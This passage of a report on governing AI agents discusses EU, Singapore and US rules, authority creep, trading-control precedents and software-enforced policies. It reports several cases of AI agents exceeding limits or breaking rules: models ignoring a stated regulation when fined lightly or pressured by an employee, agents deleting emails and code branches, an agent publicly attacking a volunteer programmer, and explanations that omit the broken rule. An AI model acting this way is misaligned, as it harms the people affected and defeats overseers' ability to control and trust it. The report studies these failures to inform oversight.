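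The proof also has a serious problem. Suppose a loop has Λ = 0.7 and we distinguish only two outcomes: the firm gets ten chairs, or it gets some other number. If nobody outside the loop affects the first outcome, nobody outside affects the second. The earlier result then implies that no member can give either outcome a probability above 0.3. But one of the two must happen, so their probabilities must add up to 1. The claimed limit on foresight therefore can't be true in general, and the theorem depends on it. The mistake is to treat an agent's unpredictable actions as if they made every result unpredictable. The office manager may have no idea which store an agent will choose and still be almost certain that it will buy chairs.

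Even a corrected theorem would leave out the parties that matter most in court. It applies only when nobody outside the loop between the office manager and the agent affects the outcome. The deployer is outside that loop, and its failure to add a check for repeated orders clearly affected the outcome here, so the theorem doesn't cover this case.

Cases below the threshold are also a problem, because the model lets software bear responsibility. If the doctor and the two AI systems in the hospital example had equal foresight, the paper's method would assign two thirds of the responsibility to the systems, and a patient couldn't collect damages from either one.

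Courts aren't bound by the four conditions. Strict product liability can make a producer pay for a defect it couldn't have foreseen, and employers pay for their employees' careless mistakes even when the employers did nothing wrong. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the full amount from any one of several defendants, who then argue over their shares. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this last rule as a precedent for the collective forms of accountability they think highly autonomous systems will need. They also accept that responsibility can always add up to 1 if we drop the requirement that those who bear it caused and foresaw the outcome.

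Courts can also decide that nobody else has to pay, which leaves the architecture firm to bear the loss even if it did little or nothing to cause it. This breaks the paper's condition that responsibility must be fully allocated, but the law has always dealt with many accidents this way.

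## Do rules written for AI systems fit agents?

General AI laws apply to agents, but they work best for a system with one fixed purpose whose output a person reads before it takes effect. Under the EU's AI Act, an office agent bought to schedule meetings can become a high-risk system when someone asks it to rank job applicants. Quite possibly nobody would notice the change, and the resulting duties don't start until December 2027. Singapore's detailed advice on agents isn't binding, and neither is American banking regulators' guidance on models, which leaves agents out. Most existing duties are broad enough to cover agents if regulators explain how they apply. The clearest gap is that an organisation can keep giving an agent more power to act without having to review the original approval.

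### What makes a system high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act covers systems that operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent that sends emails or spends money clearly fits this definition. How strict the rules are depends mainly on the system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3 defines as the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

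A system is generally high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. Classifying by intended purpose suits a program that only screens CVs, but a general office agent is harder to classify because its users decide what it is for, sometimes several times a day.

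More autonomy doesn't by itself move a system into the high-risk category. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter and one that rejects them on its own are both high-risk. An agent that can spend $100,000 on office chairs without supervision, or accept new payment terms in an email, is not, because neither activity is on the list of high-risk uses.

### Can a person oversee an agent in the way Article 14 requires?

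Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, stay aware of the tendency to over-trust it, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and stop the system safely.

A recruiter can disregard a ranking only if she sees it before it takes effect. If an agent ranks the applicants and sends the rejections within the same minute, she has no chance to do so, and a second email can't fully undo a rejection. A stop button suits agents better, but it helps only if somebody is watching or the product waits before sending.

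Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. A provider could ask a person to approve only rejections, hold all outgoing messages for an hour, or rely on monitoring. This flexibility is sensible, because people approved many dangerous commands in a vendor's test. But it leaves providers to guess what effective oversight means for an agent that works overnight.

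### Who has the duties, and from when?

Under the Act, a *provider* develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses the system in its work. The firm that sells a scheduling assistant, called the deployer in earlier examples, is therefore the provider under the Act, and its business customer is the deployer.

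Providers of high-risk systems have most of the duties. They must manage risks, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping and assess whether the system complies. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that Colorado's law on automated decision-making also divides duties by role. The paper advises companies to define each party's role in their contracts.

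Under Article 25, a customer can become a system's provider without building anything, if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, although it must normally supply information and technical help.

In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those duties would have begun. The main dates are now:

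| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment |
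| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

### The scheduling agent that ranks applicants

Suppose a Dutch logistics company with sixty employees buys a general office agent to schedule meetings. The provider describes it as a scheduling assistant, and its terms prohibit high-risk uses. In March 2028 the company's HR manager, who already uses the agent to book interviews, gives it access to a folder of 140 job applications. Its status depends on what she asks it to do:

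| The HR manager's request | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| "Book interviews with these eight people" | Not high-risk, because she has already chosen them |
| "Put the names and phone numbers in a table" | Probably not high-risk, because this is a narrow procedural task |
| "Rank the applicants" | High-risk |
| "Rank them, invite the best eight and reject the rest" | High-risk, in the same category as the ranking alone |

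Annex III covers systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates. Article 6 makes exceptions for narrow procedural tasks and for work that prepares a human assessment, and the company might argue that a ranking is only preparation. But the exceptions don't apply to profiling, which includes automatically using personal data to evaluate someone's likely performance at work, so they almost certainly don't cover ranking applicants.

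If the request changes the agent's intended purpose, the logistics company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. Its duties then include documenting how the system works, assessing its compliance and registering it in an EU database. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and the lower cap applies to small companies. A firm of sixty people can hardly document a model it has never seen. The original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses, so it doesn't have to hand over its documentation. In practice, the company would have to stop using the agent for recruitment or buy a proper recruitment tool.

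It is less clear whether a single typed request changes a system's purpose. The company could argue that the provider, by definition, sets the intended purpose, so the HR manager misused a scheduling assistant without changing its purpose. But then the company would also escape the deployer's duty to follow instructions, which applies only to high-risk systems, and nobody would be responsible under the high-risk rules for ranking 140 people. That gives a court a good reason to reject the argument, at least if the company ranks applicants regularly.

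The provider's advertising also matters. If the provider had promised help with "everything from meetings to hiring", recruitment would arguably have been part of the intended purpose from the start, and the provider would have had the duties itself.

If the HR manager made the same request in December 2026, the high-risk rules wouldn't apply yet, but EU data protection law would. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that significantly affect people and rest solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same argument could apply to a ranking of applicants if the HR manager invites the top eight without opening any applications.

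Starting early could even be an advantage, because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were in use before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that turned its agent into a recruitment tool in 2027 might therefore avoid duties that apply to another company that did so in 2028. It is also unclear whether new instructions or permissions count as a change in design.

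#### Who would notice?

At first, probably nobody would notice that the agent had become a high-risk system. The HR manager typed one more request into a program she uses every day. The provider may be able to see that the agent opened a folder, but perhaps not why. The company must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but it can do so only if it knows it is using one. The authorities might find out if a rejected applicant complained, but applicants would be unlikely to complain unless they suspected that software was involved.

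A check in the product would be more reliable. It could detect a request to rank applicants, explain the legal problem and refer the HR manager to whoever is responsible for compliance. A less direct request would be harder to detect. If she wrote "fill Thursday's eight interview slots from this folder", the agent would have to choose eight of the 140 applicants by some standard of its own, though she might reasonably think she had asked only for scheduling.

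### When an adviser starts to act

Authority creep is a gradual increase in what an agent may do by itself while its organisation continues to rely on the original approval. Saxena, in *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services*, describes it in payment systems that began by flagging unusual transactions and waiting for a person to act. Because the systems were reliable, the institutions relaxed the confirmation requirements. They also raised the limits on what the systems could do alone and connected them to more software. Each change was reasonable, but according to Saxena, no one decided on the overall increase in authority. Eighteen months later, the institutions were still governing a high-risk system as if it were a cautious pilot project.

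The evidence for this account is thin. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) calls authority creep and unclear accountability the dominant failure modes in practice, but its only source for the financial cases is Saxena. Her article relies on conversations with banks and payment networks over the previous year. She names no institutions, gives no figures, and promotes a risk-classification tool from the Responsible AI Institute, where she works. Her article may well describe a real problem, but it can't show how common that problem is.

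Software development provides better evidence that people loosen controls over time. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent work without approval more often than beginners did, and Anthropic later changed the default for everyone. However, Anthropic announced the change, and users can see which mode they are in. Saxena's cases are more worrying because several teams made small changes and nobody seems to have assessed their combined effect.

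The AI Act deals better with changes in a system's purpose than with gradual increases in its authority. A payments agent that detects fraud is outside the Annex III category for credit scoring, which expressly excludes fraud detection, and it stays outside it when the bank lets it block transactions by itself. A recruitment system is high-risk from the start, but its provider may not need to assess it again when a customer switches on automatic rejections. A new assessment is necessary only after a *substantial modification*, which excludes changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment.

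Saxena proposes classifying an agent again whenever its powers, tools or access to data change materially. Mayer Brown gives similar advice, and suggests that contracts list what an agent may do freely, what needs approval and what it may never do. Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Suppose a bank reviews an agent only when a single change raises its payment limit by at least 50 per cent. Five increases of 40 per cent would then take the limit from $1,000 to about $5,400 without a review. If the bank instead compared each new limit with the one it originally approved, the second increase, to $1,960, would trigger a review.

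Software could enforce such a rule. Joshi and colleagues have built a prototype that checks each action against an organisation's policies before the agent acts. They propose storing the limit on an agent's autonomy among those policies, so that a team would need permission from a higher authority to raise it. They still have to develop the procedure for granting that permission, and the software wouldn't help with a limit nobody had thought to include.

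### Singapore's advice for agents

The most detailed official document on agents is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's government body for digital industries. IMDA published it in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than sixty companies. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. It recommends that they limit risks beforehand, make people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

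IMDA separates an agent's *action-space*, what its tools and permissions let it do, from its *autonomy*, its freedom to decide how to reach a goal. This addresses the problem the EU's classification misses. An organisation assessing the payments agent would look at what the agent can change, whether anyone can undo those changes and how much the agent decides by itself, even if its purpose had not changed.

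The January version of IMDA's framework recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also says approval requests should be short and clear, organisations should check whether approval still works, and users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. The last rule would stop a junior employee from letting an agent read the salary files, but it wouldn't stop the HR manager in the example, who is entitled to read every application.

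One case study that IMDA added in May comes from Dayos, a business software company whose agent handles internal IT requests. Dayos scored each kind of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether it could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, it finds the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

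This is a good example of setting limits by action, but the categories have an edge case. Requests for access are in the first group, which Dayos considers fully reversible, while changes to permissions are in the third. Giving a colleague access to a folder seems to belong in both. Dayos can withdraw the access later, but the colleague will still know what she read.

### What the American documents require

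In February 2026, the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on AI agents with *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. The programme covers industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other software, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's page for the programme, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), refers to "voluntary guidelines". NIST asked for comments and promised further documents, so the launch was a plan for writing standards and didn't impose any. The work on security and identity should help a company find out which agent did something, but not whether the agent should have been allowed to do it.

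Two months later, the US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve issued the new text, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In its third footnote, the regulators do exclude generative and agentic AI, which they call "novel and rapidly evolving", but they tell banks to use their own risk management to decide what controls such systems need.

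American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out agents for themselves. That is true, but the exclusion matters less than it might seem, because the guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve says that ignoring it won't lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. A bank could therefore still get into trouble if its agent recklessly sent customers' money to the wrong accounts.

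The guidance would fit agents badly even without the footnote. It defines a model as a complex method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and model risk as the possible financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. These definitions work well for a bank officer who reads a credit estimate and approves a loan, but an agent that reads a customer's email and sends a payment may never produce an estimate for anyone to read.

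Part of the guidance would still be useful for agents. The Federal Reserve advises banks to analyse the new use and review the existing controls when they extend a model beyond its original use. The institutions in Saxena's account failed to do roughly this. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, so the regulators may have meant the exclusion to be temporary.

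| Document | Who it is for | What it requires for agents | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers | Duties that depend mainly on the system's purpose | Yes, but most high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Nothing, but it recommends limits, approval for important actions, testing and monitoring | No |
| NIST's initiative | Companies and bodies that develop standards | Nothing | No |
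| SR 26-2 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Nothing specific, because it leaves agents to banks' own risk management | No |

The risks that Singapore's framework for agentic AI describes are particularly relevant to organisations that handle sensitive data, such as financial institutions and healthcare providers, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

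### Do agents need rules of their own?

There is a good case for keeping the existing rules. The AI Act already covers autonomous systems, requires stronger oversight for more autonomous ones and has a rule for customers who change a system's purpose. Data protection and equality law apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent rejects an applicant. A separate law for agents would have to define them, and researchers and companies haven't agreed on a definition. One that covered every model with a tool would treat a program that runs one web search like one that manages a company's bank account.

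A detailed law could also become outdated quickly. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase asks for practices that are concrete enough to follow but don't prescribe particular technology. A large bank has an interest in flexible rules, but Claude Code's default did change from human approval to automatic review within a year, and a law requiring either method would soon have been outdated.

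The incidents so far, however, give some support to the view in *Mind the Gap* that the problem is structural. The agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, the one that deleted emails and the invented one that bought a thousand chairs weren't doing anything on the EU's high-risk list, so even perfect guidance on Article 14 wouldn't apply to them. Ordinary civil law might still compensate the victims, but only after the damage is done.

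Recent American state laws on advanced AI don't fill this gap either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns catastrophic risks, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It mentions AI that acts without meaningful human oversight only in connection with harm on that scale. The thousand chairs cost about one ten-thousandth of the $1 billion threshold. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harm from the most advanced models.

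The European Commission could settle part of the dispute without new legislation. Article 6 requires it to publish guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk, and a general office agent that starts to rank applicants would be a good example. Mayer Brown's November 2026 examples of frameworks for agents included Singapore's and NIST's but none from the Commission. The list wasn't meant to be complete, so the omission is only weak evidence that the Commission had published nothing comparable. Data protection authorities have been more active. Inside Global Tech's *Agentic AI* reports that the French, British and Spanish authorities have all commented on agents.

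Guidance could explain when a new request changes a system's purpose and what effective oversight means for an agent that acts immediately, but it couldn't create a duty to review an agent whose powers grow while its purpose stays the same. That would take a new rule, which could be fairly short. An organisation that lets an agent take a new kind of consequential action, or affect a new group of people, would have to review its approval and record who agreed. The rule would have to exempt small changes, or managers would soon sign the reviews as carelessly as users click on approval prompts. In the logistics company, it would have applied when the HR manager gave the agent access to the folder of applications, before the agent had ranked anyone.

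## How can recurring edge cases become settled rules?

Governance edge cases become easier to settle as they become more common. Few companies would draft a policy for a question that comes up once a decade, but a company that faces the same question every morning can answer it once and reuse the answer. Automated trading went through something similar, and its history suggests that rules work best when software enforces them before an action takes effect. Rules that an agent only reads are less reliable. In one experiment, two models followed a regulation in every trial when no fine was mentioned, but ignored it in most trials when a small fine was mentioned.

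Written rules help most when many cases raise the same few questions. Suppose a firm's agents raise a hundred unsettled cases a day, and eighty of them come down to five questions, such as whether an agent may accept a client's new payment terms. Five sentences in a policy could then settle those eighty cases. The other twenty would still need a person's judgement, and a rule for any one of them would be wasted if the question never came up again.

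### The precedent of automated trading

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, on 3 November 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers trade under the brokers' own market identifiers, codes that give access to an exchange, without checking the orders first. The rule banned this "unfiltered" access. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop an order from reaching the exchange if it looks like an error or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and to review these controls regularly.

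Most of the rule applied from 14 July 2011 and the rest from 30 November. It was already in force on 1 August 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a software error.

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong. Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on that function, so some orders activated it again on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had also moved the code that counted completed trades, without retesting the old function. The function therefore kept ordering shares that Knight had already bought or sold,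 much as the invented purchasing assistant bought one chair a thousand times. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to some 4 million trades.

Knight had several chances to stop this. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven working servers, which made it worse.

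Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was small compared with the loss. Under the settled rule, the SEC had to prove only that Knight lacked reasonable controls, not that anyone had intended or foreseen the error. The SEC also gave other brokers an example of such a control, a check that compares the orders leaving a program with those that went in.

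The rule didn't stop later accidents either. On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 wrongly priced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour, after an employee lifted several automatic blocks. Goldman paid $7 million, according to the SEC (2015). The exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades under existing rules for obvious mistakes. The architecture firm with 990 unwanted chairs has no such rule to rely on.

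These cases don't show how many accidents the rule prevented, because an order that a broker blocks in time rarely becomes news. They are better evidence that the rule settled who must have controls than that it made trading safer. Trading is also easier to regulate than office work, since software can compare the size of every order with a limit, while an email that accepts new payment terms has no such size to check.

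### Writing down what an agent may do

The simplest proposal for agents is a written scope of authority, with checkpoints before irreversible actions. It settles doubts about permission in advance, and the freelance designer could have written one in a few minutes:

| Action | Rule for the agent |
|---|---|
| Propose or accept a meeting time in working hours | Go ahead |
| Accept a change to a price, deadline or payment term | Ask first, and show the old and new terms |
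| Permanently delete a client's messages | Never |
| Do anything else that affects another person | Ask first |

The last row covers whatever she forgot, but it could also produce so many questions that she stops reading them. Another trading accident shows how such a checkpoint can fail. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares typed a number in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA (2024), a British financial regulator. A pop-up displayed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. A further pop-up asking for final confirmation didn't stop the order.

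The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), from the other British regulator involved, distinguishes soft blocks, which a trader can override, from hard blocks, which a trader can't. Hard blocks stopped more than half of the order. But no hard block applied to the order's total value, although Citigroup's New York desk had one. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest. The two regulators fined Citigroup almost £62 million in total.

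A written scope therefore needs a few limits that nobody can override with a click, and at least one should apply to totals. Each chair was a separate $100 order, so a limit of $1,000 per order would have allowed all thousand chairs, while a limit of $1,000 per day would have stopped the agent at the eleventh.

Such a limit works well for money, but it doesn't help with an action whose importance depends on its meaning, because the software must first recognise that a friendly "yes to both" changes a contract. The designer's second rule would have settled what her agent was allowed to do, but would have protected her only if the agent had noticed that it applied.

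### Do agents follow the rules they are given?

A company can put its rules in an agent's standing instructions, but the agent may not follow them. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested whether twelve language models would, with each playing a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. The assistant had instructions to keep costs down, and an employee asked it to choose a toner cartridge supplier. Three suppliers without an environmental certificate charged between $2,800 and $3,100. Two certified suppliers charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered more slowly and offered slightly lower quality.

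The instructions also mentioned a state regulation on purchases above $1,000. Okamoto and her co-authors varied its wording and what they said about fines, and ran each combination 25 times. When the instructions said the regulation "requires" certified suppliers and didn't mention a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time. The other two did so in 96 and 83 per cent of trials.

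The researchers then added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the difference in price between the cheapest certified and uncertified suppliers. Breaking the rule was therefore cheaper on average unless an audit was certain. Compliance fell from 100 per cent to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 per cent for its Gemma 4, while five models stayed at 100 per cent. Okamoto and colleagues compare this result with a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

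Pressure from the employee had an even larger effect. In one set of trials, the instructions mentioned the regulation and the small fine without commanding anything. When the employee said the purchase was urgent, compliance fell to 9 per cent or less in every model. Adding an instruction to follow all laws regardless of what the user asked brought Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100 per cent, but no other model got above 45 per cent.

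Overall compliance in the study ranged from 43.5 to 89.5 per cent depending on the model, but this headline result is harder to interpret because it includes trials in which the instructions made certification optional and allowed any supplier. An assistant that chose a cheap supplier in those trials hadn't broken a rule. The neutral wording is also vague enough that some of the failures under time pressure may have been misunderstandings. The clearest evidence of rule-breaking comes from the trials that stated the rule as a command and added a small fine, where the models differed very widely.

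The assistants only recommended a supplier, so a person could still have rejected the recommendation. Ten of the twelve were models that anyone can download, and the other two were fast models rather than their developers' strongest, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial agents. But a company that puts a rule in an agent's instructions can't assume the agent will follow it. It would have to test its own model with the deadlines and tight budgets its staff mention.

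When the employee asked the assistant to double-check its answer, it corrected many of its wrong choices and kept at least 80 per cent of the right ones. In this case, though, the company wouldn't need to persuade the agent, because the purchasing software could reject any order above $1,000 from an uncertified supplier.

### Rules that software can enforce

The prototype by Joshi and colleagues, which checks an agent's actions against company policies, can do this for more complicated rules. The company writes its policies in a form that a program can evaluate. The program makes the decision without the language model, so neither a deadline nor a hidden instruction in an email can make it skip a rule.

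The system uses four kinds of rule. A *permission* allows an agent to take an action, and a *prohibition* forbids one. An *obligation* requires an action, often because the agent has done something it was permitted to do. For example, an agent may install software on a company computer but must then notify the head of security. A *dispensation* waives an obligation in certain cases.

Rules can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, Rule A prohibits every agent from exporting regulated data. Rule B permits an agent to export it with a waiver from the company's compliance authority. An agent with a waiver falls under both rules, so the company adds a priority rule saying that B overrides A. The program identifies who wants to do what with which data, and ignores any waiver from an issuer that the policy doesn't name:

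| What the agent presents | Which rules apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No waiver | A | Blocked |
| A waiver from another department | A | Blocked |
| A waiver from the compliance authority | A and B, and B has priority | Allowed |

Someone with authority resolved the conflict by deciding that a waiver should override the ban, and the software applies that decision every time. The method therefore suits conflicts that keep coming back. A rule can also cover cases that its author never listed. If a company bans agents from reading health records and later classifies genetic test results as health records, the ban automatically covers those results.

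The program blocks any action that no rule covers. This is safe, but it can stop harmless work. In another of the paper's examples, Joshi and colleagues describe a payments agent that needs approval from the treasury department for high-value payments. But the only permission to make payments in their printed rules requires treasury approval, so, taken literally, the agent couldn't pay a $20 invoice without it. The example is only an illustration, and one more permission would fix it, but specialists wrote it, and they acknowledge that writing such policies takes experts in both governance and logic.

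The program must also classify each action correctly. It can easily detect that a payment is for $50,000, but recognising that an email changes a contract would probably take another language model, which could make mistakes. Speed is less of a problem, since the prototype reached each decision in under ten milliseconds in early measurements. However, the prototype only simulated the check on whether a waiver was genuine.

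### Identifiers and logs

A company's internal rules don't help a stranger who receives a message from its agent and wants to know who is responsible. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines agent identifiers and activity logs. Identifiers show that an agent is involved and can link it to whoever runs it, while logs record what it did.

Rules for agents could again follow the model of trading, where a broker is legally responsible for all trading under its market identifier, even if a customer placed the order, as the SEC explained when it adopted the market access rule. A similar rule would make the company behind an agent's identifier responsible for whatever the agent does under it. That company could still recover its losses from the user or the developer, but the person affected would know whom to contact. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom an agent attacked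 in a blog post, had to wait for the agent's operator to come forward anonymously.

The system works for trading because nobody can reach an exchange without going through a broker. The internet has no equivalent checkpoint, so someone running an agent on their own computer can leave out the identifier. Individual platforms could require identifiers, but agents that identify themselves risk getting banned. Identifiers will therefore probably work best for payments and logins, where a bank or website already decides whom to let in. They are more useful for establishing who is responsible for an agent than whether it had permission.

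Logs can help establish whether an agent had permission to act. The prototype by Joshi and colleagues records which rule decided each action and which version of the policy was in force. If a customer disputed a payment six months later, the company could check whether the agent had followed the rules in force at the time, even if they had since changed. The log doesn't yet contain everything needed to reconstruct a decision. It also has no special protection against tampering, which matters if the company that keeps the log is the one accused of the mistake.

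An agent's own explanation is also useful evidence, but it can be incomplete. Okamoto and colleagues examined 6,743 cases in which an assistant chose an uncertified supplier. In 96 per cent of them, the assistant mentioned the regulation in its explanation, so a reviewer could have noticed the problem. In the other 4 per cent, it wrote only about price, quality or delivery. The two models that left out the regulation most often were among the four that complied most, so choosing a compliant model doesn't guarantee that its failures will be easy to spot.

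Somebody also has to read the records. Knight's 97 emails accurately recorded the problem before the disaster, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't look at such messages. Logs also raise privacy problems, which Chan and colleagues discuss. A full record of what the designer's agent did would include her clients' emails.

### Learning from incident reports

A log can settle a dispute about one action, but writing a good rule usually requires comparing several incidents. The deleted branches at Anthropic and the deleted emails at Meta both raise the question of what an agent may delete when asked to tidy up, but each company might see only its own incident. Someone who received both reports could write one rule for such requests, which might let agents archive things but require them to ask before deleting anything.

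To be useful for writing a rule, such reports would have to include what the user had asked for, what the agent did, which policy applied and whether anybody had approved the action, as well as the damage. Reports of near misses would also help, because they show where a control worked.

Companies can still draw too narrow a lesson. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data after the market had opened. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. According to the SEC, it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. A company whose agent deleted emails could make the same mistake by adding a rule about inboxes but not shared folders.

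Reporting works poorly for small cases. The Australian inquiry recommended deadlines for serious incidents, and the designer would hardly file a report about payment terms. If everyone reported every case, there would be too many reports to read. The open-source project curl had a similar problem with reports of security flaws. According to Manita and Amari, AI-generated reports pushed the number to about eight times its usual level. None of them turned out to be valid, whereas at least 15 per cent of reports had been before. Curl closed its reward programme in February 2026.

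A better system might have companies report serious incidents individually and small ones as totals, such as how often their software had blocked an agent from accepting new contract terms. A sudden rise in one category would show regulators and other companies where a rule was needed.

### How six open-source projects responded

Open-source software offers a small natural experiment, because many projects faced the same flood of AI-generated code and wrote different rules. Manita and Amari compared the policies of six projects and foundations as they stood in early May 2026. Only two of them explicitly address an agent that contributes with no human behind it:

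| Organisation | What the policy requires | Does it address autonomous agents? |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | A human must review AI-generated code and be able to answer questions about it | Yes, it bans them |
| matplotlib | Contributors must understand their changes and explain why they are right | Yes, it bans them and may report offenders to GitHub |
| OpenInfra | Contributors must label AI-generated code and understand it | No |
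| SymPy | Contributors must disclose AI use and understand the code | No |
| Apache | Recommends a label and gives advice on licences | No |
| Linux Foundation | Gives advice on licences and copyright | No |

The agent that attacked Shambaugh had offered code to two of these projects. Matplotlib rejected it under its ban. SymPy had no ban, but its contributors recognised the account and rejected the code. The written rule therefore didn't change whether the code got in. It gave matplotlib a clear reason for refusing, but it didn't prevent the attack, and the agent used the ban to argue against Shambaugh.

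The incident also changed little. On 13 February, Manita proposed adding a restriction on autonomous agents to SymPy's policy. The project closed his proposal on 9 March without adopting it, and the issue was still open on 7 May. Manita has an interest in presenting the gap as important, but the dates are on the public record.

The existing rules came from much less dramatic cases. LLVM wrote its policy after what it called "nuisance contributions" increased during 2025, although one widely discussed submission prompted the proposal. SymPy's members started discussing low-quality AI contributions in October 2025 and had a policy by the time the agent arrived. Reviewers in both projects had seen the same problem often enough to agree on a rule, but one agent's unusual attack did not lead SymPy to agree on a new one.

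Projects also learned from one another. In 2023, Apache introduced a label for AI-generated code, which it recommended but did not require. OpenInfra later adopted the same label and made it mandatory. A rule can start as a suggestion in one place and become stricter elsewhere once people have seen it work, which takes less work than having every organisation settle the same question from scratch.

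Six organisations and one agent are far too few to show which policy works best, and projects that chose stricter rules may have differed in other ways. But none of the six limits how many contributions an account may submit, although reviewers' lack of time was one of the main reasons for writing the policies. Such a limit would apply to everyone, so it wouldn't depend on recognising agents, as a ban does.

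### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues would prevent many of these cases from arising. They argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as users give up more control. They are mainly concerned about systems that can write and run their own code beyond any limits people have set. They prefer agents that leave some control with a human, even if these are less convenient.

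The evidence on written rules supports their caution. An agent restrained only by instructions is hard to trust if the mention of a fine or a deadline can make it ignore them. People also catch mistakes that automatic controls miss. At Citigroup, the trader who had entered the wrong number noticed it about 15 minutes later, before either monitoring team had alerted him.

The strongest reply is that an agent's freedom is a poor measure of the harm it can do. An agent that sends meeting reminders all year without supervision is highly autonomous but nearly harmless. One that asks before each payment can still empty a bank account if its user approves every request. In the experiment with professional testers, people let through about six in seven dangerous commands. Nominal human control may therefore protect people less than restricting what the agent can access. A ban would also be hard to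 enforce, since a user can often make an agent much more autonomous by changing a setting.

The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. An agent that can't change its spending limit isn't fully autonomous in the sense that most worries Mitchell and her colleagues, even if it works all night without asking anyone. The remaining dispute is over how much to trust such limits when an agent's actions are harder to count than its spending.

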